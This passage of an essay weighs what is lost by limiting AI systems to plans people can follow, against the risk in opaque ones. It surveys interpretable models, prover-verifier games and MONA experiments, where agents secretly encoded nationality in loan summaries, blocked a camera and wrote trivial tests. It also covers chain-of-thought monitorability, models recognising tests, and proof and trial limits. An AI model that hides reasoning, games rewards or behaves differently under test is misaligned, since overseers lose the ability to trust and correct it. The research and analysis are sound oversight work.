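legibility cost = value of the best plan − value of the best plan that reviewers can follow

Restricting an AI to plans people can follow can't improve the best plan available, because the AI could have offered any of those plans without the restriction. How much worse the best plan becomes depends on what the reviewers understand. Teaching a tenth-century reader about pressure and heat would let them follow more plans and so reduce the loss.

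Suppose an opaque plan is worth 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it hides a harm. The best legible plan is worth 60 and, for simplicity, is certainly safe. If the opaque plan is in fact harmless, the restriction costs 40. The operator doesn't know whether it is harmless, so the useful comparison is with its average value, given a chance *p* of hidden harm:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

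This falls below 60 when *p* exceeds 40/1,100, or about 3.6 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance of harm, the opaque plan is worth 89 on average, so the operator should prefer it. At 5 per cent it is worth 45, so the operator does better with the restriction.

The threshold above which the restriction is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. It would be about 0.4 per cent if the hidden harm were ten times as bad, and about 8 per cent if the best legible plan were worth only 10.

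The operator has no easy way to estimate *p*, the chance that something is wrong with steps the operator can't follow. The AI could supply a figure, but then the operator would be trusting the AI again. A record of earlier opaque plans would help, if they were similar enough. But about 81 of them in a row would have to turn out harmless before the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm was below 3.6 per cent. Some harms also take ten years to appear. Researchers have had more success measuring the other side of the comparison, how much worse AI systems do when they have to be legible.

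### Models restricted to human concepts

An AI restricted to plans people can follow may sometimes perform just as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using an opaque model for important decisions and then explaining its outputs with a second method. She wants people to build interpretable models from the start, and argues that these often lose no accuracy. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict whether someone will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

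In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that anyone ever needs an opaque model for a high-stakes decision, and say that most people who use machine learning never try to make an interpretable one. Similarly, when an AI tells its operators that its best plan is opaque, perhaps nobody has looked hard for a legible plan that is just as good.

The argument is much less convincing for plans that rely on concepts people lack. Rules about age and past offences do well because people had already named the relevant factors and recorded them in a table. Nobody could have found the air conditioner by searching for a simpler rule about ice and streams.

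Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, restrict a network to concepts that people have chosen. As *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains, the network works in two stages. The first identifies which concepts are present in an image, such as whiskers and a tail. The second receives only those concepts and determines whether the animal is a cat, so a person can check what the decision was based on. But foxes also have whiskers and a tail. If the chosen concepts include nothing that distinguishes foxes from cats, such as the shape of the muzzle, the second stage can't tell them apart, however well its developers train it.

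This restriction usually makes a network less accurate than an unrestricted one. Researchers have tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, a few extra neurons that carry information the concepts miss. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that this undermines the purpose of the design, since part of the decision no longer depends on anything a person can read. It instead trains the second stage to imitate an opaque network. That can help the model make better use of the concepts on its list, but it can't supply information the list leaves out, so it would not help with the foxes.

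Accuracy can also rise because a model's concepts stop matching their labels. *Clarity* (2026) compared several kinds of bottleneck model and found that high accuracy often came with a loss of concept precision. A network can keep the label "whiskers" on a number but use that number to encode something else that helps it identify cats. The label is still readable, but it no longer describes what the number represents. Researchers who compare only accuracy would therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost by requiring legibility, because some of the models they count as legible no longer are.

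### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

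The researchers then added a second, much weaker model to the training. The strong model, called the prover, writes solutions, and the weak one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including the incorrect ones that fooled it in earlier rounds.
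2. The prover plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it earns them for incorrect solutions that do.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, until they could judge them about as well as the original model's. But the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their accuracies at 60 and 80 per cent. Training for legibility therefore left the helpful prover about 20 percentage points less accurate, on problems that are easy for current models.

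In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and it produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. They could not rule out that they had chosen poor settings, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. An operator reviewing plans from an AI far beyond human ability could likewise be unable to check them.

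Kirchner and colleagues also thought they might have overstated the loss in accuracy, because their prover had to solve each problem and explain the solution in the same text. They suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2, an open model from 2023, as both solver and translator. The translator had to keep the solver's answer while making the solution convincing to a small verifier.

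| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The penalty almost disappeared. However, nobody checked whether people could follow the translations, which Kim and Lee describe only as generally shorter and more structured. They also say the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof.

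The translator has to preserve the solver's answer, but it may give entirely different reasons for it. This is fine in mathematics, as it was with Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59. But a plan that works only through an unfamiliar mechanism may have no valid explanation in the operator's terms. Neither experiment measured how much performance would be lost in such a case, since the contractors knew all the concepts used in school maths.

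Without special training, better models may also become harder for weaker ones to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested this with 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. The researchers showed a weak model the opening part of each piece and recorded whether it could then reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But the correlation is modest, and Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the four most accurate models, produced the most helpful reasoning, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow.

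### Rewarding steps that an overseer can foresee to be good

Many AI systems act in a series of steps, and an early step may make sense only because of a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to stop an agent from learning such plans unless a person could see the point of each step.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Ordinarily the agent learns to choose the action *a* that leads to the largest total reward, including rewards that arrive much later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, ignores those later rewards and trains the agent to maximise:

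*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the current situation and *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward. The overseer sets the approval *r*ᴬ before seeing the outcome, by estimating how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer expects its steps to help. It would get no credit for building a compressor unless the overseer could see how a compressor might cool a house.

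Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. It earned rewards for correct tests, regardless of how thorough they were. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass, and then wrote bad programs. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of thorough tests.

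In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to secretly encode nationality in its summaries and scored higher than an agent without that information could. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

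The third was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training over a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box, which let it score twice, but the MONA agent did not learn to do this.

In all of these settings, the agent gave up only reward that its developers didn't want it to earn. An operator should worry instead about losing plans that are good but incomprehensible. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would find such a move "difficult, if not impossible" to learn, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand.

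The MONA paper also proves that how much performance the agent loses depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval matched the future value of each action under the best possible play, the MONA agent would be optimal. If it matched how well a human expert would do after each action, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore exceed human performance, and an overseer with better foresight reduces the performance lost by keeping plans legible.

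In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's foresight by testing each step and looking at the result. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each case, and the agent again learned to signal nationality, this time through the tone of its summaries. They warn of a similar problem if the overseer relies on a much better forecaster. The forecaster may correctly predict that a step will earn a high reward without providing an explanation, and the overseer then approves a plan it does not understand. This warning conflicts with judging plans by their consequences, which depends on such forecasts.

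In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought those systems could do only limited harm, so developers could rely on noticing and correcting bad behaviour. They intended MONA for later systems whose failures people might not notice.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

Restricting an AI to plans people can follow may sacrifice less performance when the AI works with a partner than it would have for AlphaGo, which played Move 37 alone. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade and colleagues, 2024) studied chess engines that share a game with a weaker partner. In one format, the partner who makes each move is chosen at random. In another, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move for a piece of that type. An engine that plays the best move by its own standards can leave its partner in a position that only a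 stronger player could handle.

The researchers built engines that allow for their partner's mistakes. These engines were weaker than an AlphaZero-style engine in ordinary chess but beat it in both formats where engine and partner share the play. Likewise, the best plan for an AI working alone may be a poor one for people who must carry out half of it. In such cases, comparing solo performance exaggerates how much is lost by restricting the AI to plans people can follow.

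These games are only an analogy, because the weaker partners were also engines and nobody asked them to approve anything. A move can leave a weaker player in a comfortable position even if that player doesn't understand why it was good.

### Reasoning in words and in vectors

A model can reason in steps without writing out a chain of thought. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes latent reasoning, in which the model uses its internal state from one step as the input to the next. This state is a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model uses words only to give its answer.

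*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains the appeal of reasoning in vectors instead of words in terms of bandwidth. If a model chooses each word from a vocabulary of 100,000, the word can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers with 4 reliable bits each could carry 16,000 bits. These are upper limits, and a model may use only a small part of the extra capacity. But a model that must write down every step might have to discard information it could have used.

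Experiments so far don't show that reasoning in vectors is better overall than reasoning in words. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares the two on small research models. Words did better on grade-school arithmetic (42.9 per cent), while vectors did better on tasks that involve exploring many possible routes (97.0 per cent). The paper's explanation is that choosing a word commits the model to one line of reasoning, which helps with exact calculation, while a vector can keep several lines open at once. If that pattern holds for large models, requiring words would do little harm to some plans but considerably worsen those that need a wide search.

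Vectors aren't necessarily unreadable either. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that the arrangement of a model's vectors closely mirrored that of written reasoning, and that changing the vectors could steer the model. This is mildly encouraging, but Gröger and colleagues showed that similarity scores of this general kind can be high for unrelated reasons. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) concludes that how well people can monitor a model depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether it reasons in words. An outside operator who sees only the finished plan usually lacks that access, so the written steps still matter a lot to them.

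*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, its lead author says people were lucky that models learned from human language and then learned to reason in it before acting. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose readable reasoning. Besides latent reasoning, these include training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, and accidentally letting that reasoning affect the model's grade. Developers could therefore lose legibility without intending to.

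### Rivals who accept opaque plans

An operator who insists on legible plans may lose to a competitor who doesn't, even when the restriction is wise. In the worked example, suppose opaque plans carry a 5 per cent chance of hidden harm, so that on average they are worth 45 and legible ones 60. A careful company that carries out ten legible plans earns 600. A reckless company that carries out ten opaque plans has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of avoiding harm and earning 1,000. Most reckless companies will therefore look better run than the careful one, at least for a while.

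Competition is worse when somebody else suffers the harm. If a company bears only a tenth of the 1,000, an opaque plan is worth 100 − 200*p* to it, and the company will prefer that plan as long as *p* is below 20 per cent. For everyone affected, taken together, the opaque plan is better only when *p* is below 3.6 per cent.

One response is to reduce the drawbacks of legibility, as Kim and Lee tried to do, so that companies give it up less readily. Another is to apply the restriction only where the possible harm is large. Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions, and an operator can reasonably let an AI use incomprehensible methods to recommend films.

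Rivals could also agree on a common rule, but each would need a way to know that the others were following it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wants companies to publish regular, externally verified reports on how far their models' designs allow complex reasoning that never appears in words. It suggests measuring opaque serial depth, a Google DeepMind concept that is roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can take without writing anything readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes indicators for five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. One is that reading a model's reasoning reveals more than watching its actions.

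Disclosure makes an agreement possible but gives nobody a reason to sign it. The idea does have some support inside competing companies, since researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues. Verification also looks feasible, because outsiders can check a model's design more easily than every plan it produces.

### Plans that are readable but misleading

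Yudkowsky objects to rewarding an AI for being understandable because the obvious measures reward something else. The same objection applies to restricting an AI to plans people can follow, since a plan can use only familiar words and still leave out whatever would make its readers refuse it. In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds and contractors caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

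The loan experiment contains a more worrying case, because the misleading text was largely accurate. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed the nationality as Welsh, the ordinary agent's summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary stressed how little disposable income was left. A reader would have found either summary clear and had no reason to suspect that nationality had affected it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) accordingly treats readability and faithfulness as separate properties.

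The best reply is to require that people can follow the plan itself, not just an explanation that comes with it. Rudin makes the same distinction about models. If a short list of rules makes the decision, nobody has to wonder whether the rules accurately describe how it was made. The same goes for a plan if people can see that its written steps are enough to produce the result. An operator could reject any plan whose stated steps don't seem sufficient, even when the AI predicts success.

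This doesn't protect the operator from a familiar step with an unfamiliar effect. MONA can't prevent that either, since it removes the incentive to build up a deception over several steps but not the incentive to fool the overseer in one. The worked example was therefore too generous in assuming that legible plans are certainly safe. If its legible plan also had a 1 per cent chance of hiding a harm of 1,000, that plan would be worth 49.4 on average, and the restriction would be worthwhile only if the opaque plan's chance of harm exceeded about 4.6 per cent. If the legible plan's chance of harm were 5 per cent, it would be worth only 7, and the threshold for the opaque plan would rise to about 8.5 per cent.

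## Approving a mechanism on tests or proofs alone

The usual way to find an unfamiliar effect hidden in a familiar step is to try the plan on a small scale. If operators need trials even for plans they understand, perhaps trials are also enough for plans they don't. On this view, the tenth-century reader should stop puzzling over the blueprint for the air conditioner and have somebody build one, install it in an empty house and check whether the house gets cooler.

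### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still don't agree on how it steadies the moods of many people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used lithium as an example in a 2019 article about whether doctors should rely on opaque AI systems, along with aspirin, which doctors had prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain.

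London argued that doctors often know that a treatment helps without knowing why, and that plausible theories have often turned out to be wrong. Demanding an explanation from an AI may therefore hold it to a standard that much of medicine doesn't meet. He would rather have careful evidence that the system is accurate for the particular job doctors want it to do.

But approving something without understanding its mechanism takes a lot of other knowledge. The dose of lithium that helps is not far below the dose that poisons. In the late 1940s, American shops sold lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt, and several people died. Doctors now measure the level of lithium in a patient's blood and regularly check the kidneys and thyroid. They can do this without knowing how lithium works, but they have to know which harms to look for, and they learned that largely from patients the drug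 had harmed.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who studied computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to trust its results. He called it essentially opaque if someone with that person's nature could never know all of those things. An air conditioner would have been opaque to people in the tenth century but isn't to an engineer today. What a person needs to know also depends on the decision. A doctor can prescribe lithium based on trials and blood tests, but a chemist who wants to design a safer version needs to know the mechanism.

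In 2023 the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that opacity matters much less when scientists use a neural network to get ideas than when they treat its output as a finding. Philosophers call these the contexts of discovery and justification. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict a property of knots, called the signature, from geometric measurements. Its accuracy was about 78 per cent, which suggested a real connection. They worked out which three measurements mattered most to the predictions, guessed a formula, found cases that broke it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a reader can accept the theorem without understanding the network.

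Duede's distinction helps when the AI is opaque but its plan is not. If an AI that nobody understands suggests thicker walls, the operator can assess thicker walls in the usual way. If it suggests an air conditioner, the operator still needs a justification, and an operator who can't follow the mechanism has to get it from trials or a proof.

### Circuits and detectors that people did not design

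Engineers have some experience with working devices that nobody fully understands. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson described a circuit that a program had evolved on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, although a signal passes through each cell in a few billionths of a second.

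The program began with 50 random settings and tried each one on the chip. It then bred a new set from the better performers, with random changes, and repeated the process. By about the 4,100th generation, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Thompson found them by holding the outputs of other cells constant and checking that the circuit still worked. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the circuit's output. One didn't send its result to any other cell, yet holding that result constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A reviewer with only the wiring diagram would have judged them useless.

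The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but gave some wrong outputs outside that range, at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of evolution produced a circuit that worked perfectly there. He planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and voltages, so that only circuits that worked across all these conditions would do well.

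So Thompson could say fairly precisely where his circuit worked, but not exactly how. *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* asks whether people need to understand bizarre circuits that work. One way to do without full understanding is to put the circuit inside a larger system that detects a failure and resets the circuit to a safe state. Engineers can keep the recovery system simple, and may even be able to prove that it works. This suits a tone detector, but it requires failures that somebody can detect and reverse.

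AI-designed wireless chips are opaque in a milder way. In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing the metal structures that carry radio signals on a chip. Engineers normally assemble these from standard shapes. Sengupta's team trained a network to predict how almost any pattern of metal would behave, then searched for patterns that met a given specification. Many of the results look random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. But the team made chips and measured them. The chips have more in common with Deep Blue's search tree than with an air conditioner in the tenth century, because the laws that govern metal and radio waves are well known and an engineer can simulate any of these patterns with ordinary software, though nobody has a short explanation of why a given pattern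 works better than a tidy one.

Gravitational-wave detectors are in between. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space and time, and LIGO, an American observatory, detects them by bouncing lasers along four-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; final version in *Physical Review X*, 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had an algorithm search for new arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. It found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a proposed successor to LIGO's current detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for each task. In simulations, the best designs were roughly three to five times as sensitive as Voyager in their target ranges.

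At first nobody could make sense of the AI's design. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Rana Adhikari would have called it ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The researchers needed months to work out what it was doing. It sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring on its way to the detector, probably to reduce quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

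Krenn and colleagues explain three of the 50 designs in detail: one for a broad range of frequencies, one for supernovae, and one for the aftermath of neutron-star collisions. They removed the parts that made little difference and matched the rest to known physics. The neutron-star design was the least intuitive, and simplifying it to make it easier to understand halved its sensitivity. They also found tricks that several designs share, but they didn't explain all 50 individually.

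Knowing the physics also helped the researchers catch bad designs. When the simulation tested too few frequencies, the algorithm produced designs with narrow spikes of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, so they tested 100. A separate calculation showed that the simplified designs with short cavities had unacceptable thermal noise, which comes from random motion in the mirror coatings. The researchers reduced it by requiring more space between the mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* adds that some components would have to match their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1 per cent. All of the results are simulated, and a simulation contains only the effects that somebody programmed into it. It could not have revealed the kind of stray influence between cells that Thompson's circuit relied on.

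Physicists did build another AI-designed experiment from Krenn's group. It entangles two particles of light that have never met, putting them in a single shared quantum state. According to Quanta Magazine, Krenn was at first convinced that the design must be wrong. His team confirmed it with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that the real experiment worked. In a press release on the German science news service idw, Krenn says that the human task is now to understand what the machine has done, so he evidently doesn't think the work ends with good test results.

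### What a clean record of tests shows

Suppose a mechanism fails with probability *p* each time it runs, and one run doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 successes in a row would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

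| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

(The approximation is poor for very small numbers, so the entry for one trial comes from the exact formula.)

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero. A rate of 1 per cent is also good enough for many purposes, and patients with a fatal disease would accept it. But a device that people use ten million times a year could still fail 100,000 times a year after passing 300 trials.

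The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Thompson's circuit would have passed 300 tests in a warm room and then given wrong outputs on a cool evening. Running 3,000 tests in the same room would have tightened the bound tenfold but still not shown whether the circuit worked at lower temperatures.

A mechanism may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and kept pollution low only during the test. Repeating that test would not have shown regulators how much the cars polluted on the road. An AI could design a harmful plan that works the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that a test of whether it would resort to blackmail was fictional, which is evidence that models can already recognise some tests.

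The calculation also fails when harms are delayed. A study that follows 3,000 people for one year and a study that follows 300 people for ten years both cover 3,000 person-years, but only the longer one can detect a harm that starts in year eight. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in these women's daughters, who typically developed it in their teens or early twenties. A trial that ended when the babies were born would have missed these cancers, however many women it included.

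For a plan that can run only once, there is no record to count. Operators can still test the parts, as engineers test a rocket's pumps and valves before a launch. In the ideal case this works surprisingly well. Suppose a plan has *k* parts, succeeds whenever they all work, and has parts that fail independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ. If operators test every part *n* times, the chance of seeing no failures at all is:

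[(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)]ⁿ

The product in the square brackets is the chance that the whole plan works. So 300 clean trials of every part are as informative as 300 clean trials of the whole plan, even though nobody has ever run the plan.

Approval then depends on the assumption that the parts will behave together as they did when tested separately. That assumption fails for Thompson's circuit, where testing each cell alone would not have revealed that a cell connected to nothing was essential. To be confident that the parts of a plan won't interact in some new way, an operator needs to know a fair amount about how the plan works. This seriously weakens the claim that tests can replace understanding, at least for plans that people can't try as a whole.

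### What a proof checker certifies

A proof doesn't need repeated trials, and nobody has to understand a proof to check it if a computer can do the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs write definitions, state a theorem and give a proof. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The author may be a stranger or a hostile AI, and the proof may be a million lines long, but this makes no difference to whether it is valid. (A Lean file can contain a placeholder where a step is missing, or extra axioms that the author has added, but Lean can list these on request.)

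Formal proofs are a big advance for an operator who has to judge an argument that no person can follow, because checking a proof is clearly easier than finding one. Whether the same is true of plans in general is disputed. Even with a proof, the operator has to read the theorem and understand what its terms mean.

Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a town's reservoir, and the operator asks for proof that the town will never run short of water. The AI supplies a formal proof, written in Lean, that stock minus demand is never less than zero. The proof uses Lean's natural numbers, which don't include negative numbers, and Lean defines 3 − 5 for them as 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the town will have enough water, because the theorem is true for every possible stock and demand, even when demand exceeds stock.

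An operator who knew this convention could quickly spot the trick, because everybody knows what it means to run short of water. If the theorem concerned a quantity the AI had invented, the operator might not know what a sensible definition would look like. The operator would then need the missing concept to judge whether the theorem's statement was the right one, and Lean can't make that judgment.

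A formal description can also be clear and still fail to match the world. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a chip, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation is faithful. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and several other compilers with randomly generated programs and found faults in all of them. One of CompCert's faults arose because its formal description of a chip omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proof held for the chip as described, but the real chip could not have run the instruction. A later stage of the process caught the mistake. After CompCert's developers fixed the faults, testing that used about six years of computer time found no further wrong translations, and no other compiler in the study did as well.

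CompCert is good evidence that proofs can make complicated systems reliable. But its developers could describe the chip because people had designed it and published how it works. If a plan relies on a physical mechanism that only the AI knows, the AI would have to supply the description as well as the proof.

Even then, the proof could greatly reduce what operators have to take on trust. A proof that an air conditioner cools a house would start from a few premises about compression and evaporation. The tenth-century reader could test each premise on a workbench and leave the rest to the checker. This combination of tests and proofs is more promising than either alone, but it can't show that the premises cover everything that matters. For example, they might all be true and still leave out that the refrigerant is poisonous.

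### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several of the claimed results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

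Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version in Lean. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, that makes about 156 with a formal proof and 216 without. For a formalized result, mathematicians need to check that the Lean statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, matches the claim in the manuscript. For the others, somebody has to read the whole argument and look for mistakes.

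Mistakes turned up almost at once, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

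The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4 per cent of the total. That figure counts only faults found by the day after publication, so it is closer to a minimum than an estimate. In the most recent of these reports, Infobae still counts three withdrawals and puts the formalized share at the same 42 per cent. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the unformalized majority. OpenAI says it will add more formal proofs.

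Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign, but not a missing citation. In August OpenAI had released a smaller set of results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Even if all the theorems are true, the company's claim that nobody had made progress on these problems for a decade could be wrong.

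Lean also can't make a manuscript comprehensible. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If that result has a formal proof, he can believe the theorem without knowing why it is true. This is frustrating for a pure mathematician but not dangerous, because a theorem has no effect until somebody applies it.

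A proof can't show how well a theorem's assumptions match the physical world. In September OpenAI claimed that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that developing the solution took 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying it took 17. The equations treat water as continuous, but real water consists of molecules. Even a correct proof that speeds in the equations can grow without limit would not show that water in a pipe could do the same. An engineer would need measurements to find where the equations stop describing water well.

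### Whether trials in stages could cover a high-stakes plan

Trials are themselves risky, so researchers test new drugs in stages. An operator could test an AI's plan the same way, first in one building, then one street, then one town, stopping at the first sign of trouble.

Suppose a plan has run *n* times without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, so an operator who doubles the total by running it *n* more times should expect at most about three failures. This is true whether *n* is 100 or 100,000. If each failure injures one person, a plan can grow from a single house to a whole country through repeated doubling with very few injuries.

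If a critic names a plan that doesn't fit this scheme, supporters of staged trials can also reply that operators can tell the AI to propose only plans that work in small steps, show their failures early and can be reversed. Like a demand for legible plans, this restriction would have a drawback, but it would allow mechanisms that nobody understands, and the air conditioner would easily satisfy it.

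The opposing case is that the expected number of failures matters less than how severe each would be. Expecting three failures is reassuring if each would injure one person, but the estimate is meaningless if a single failure would kill everybody. Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs also can't begin with a small first stage, because burning the chips in one data centre would alert the owners of all the others.

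Moreover, some harms appear only at full scale. A few thousand refrigerators with CFCs would have passed every stage of a trial because their leaks would have barely affected the ozone layer. The damage came from the total released over decades. A trial with year-long stages would also miss a delayed harm like the one in plan B, and a plan that an AI had designed to deceive could appear harmless until the last stage.

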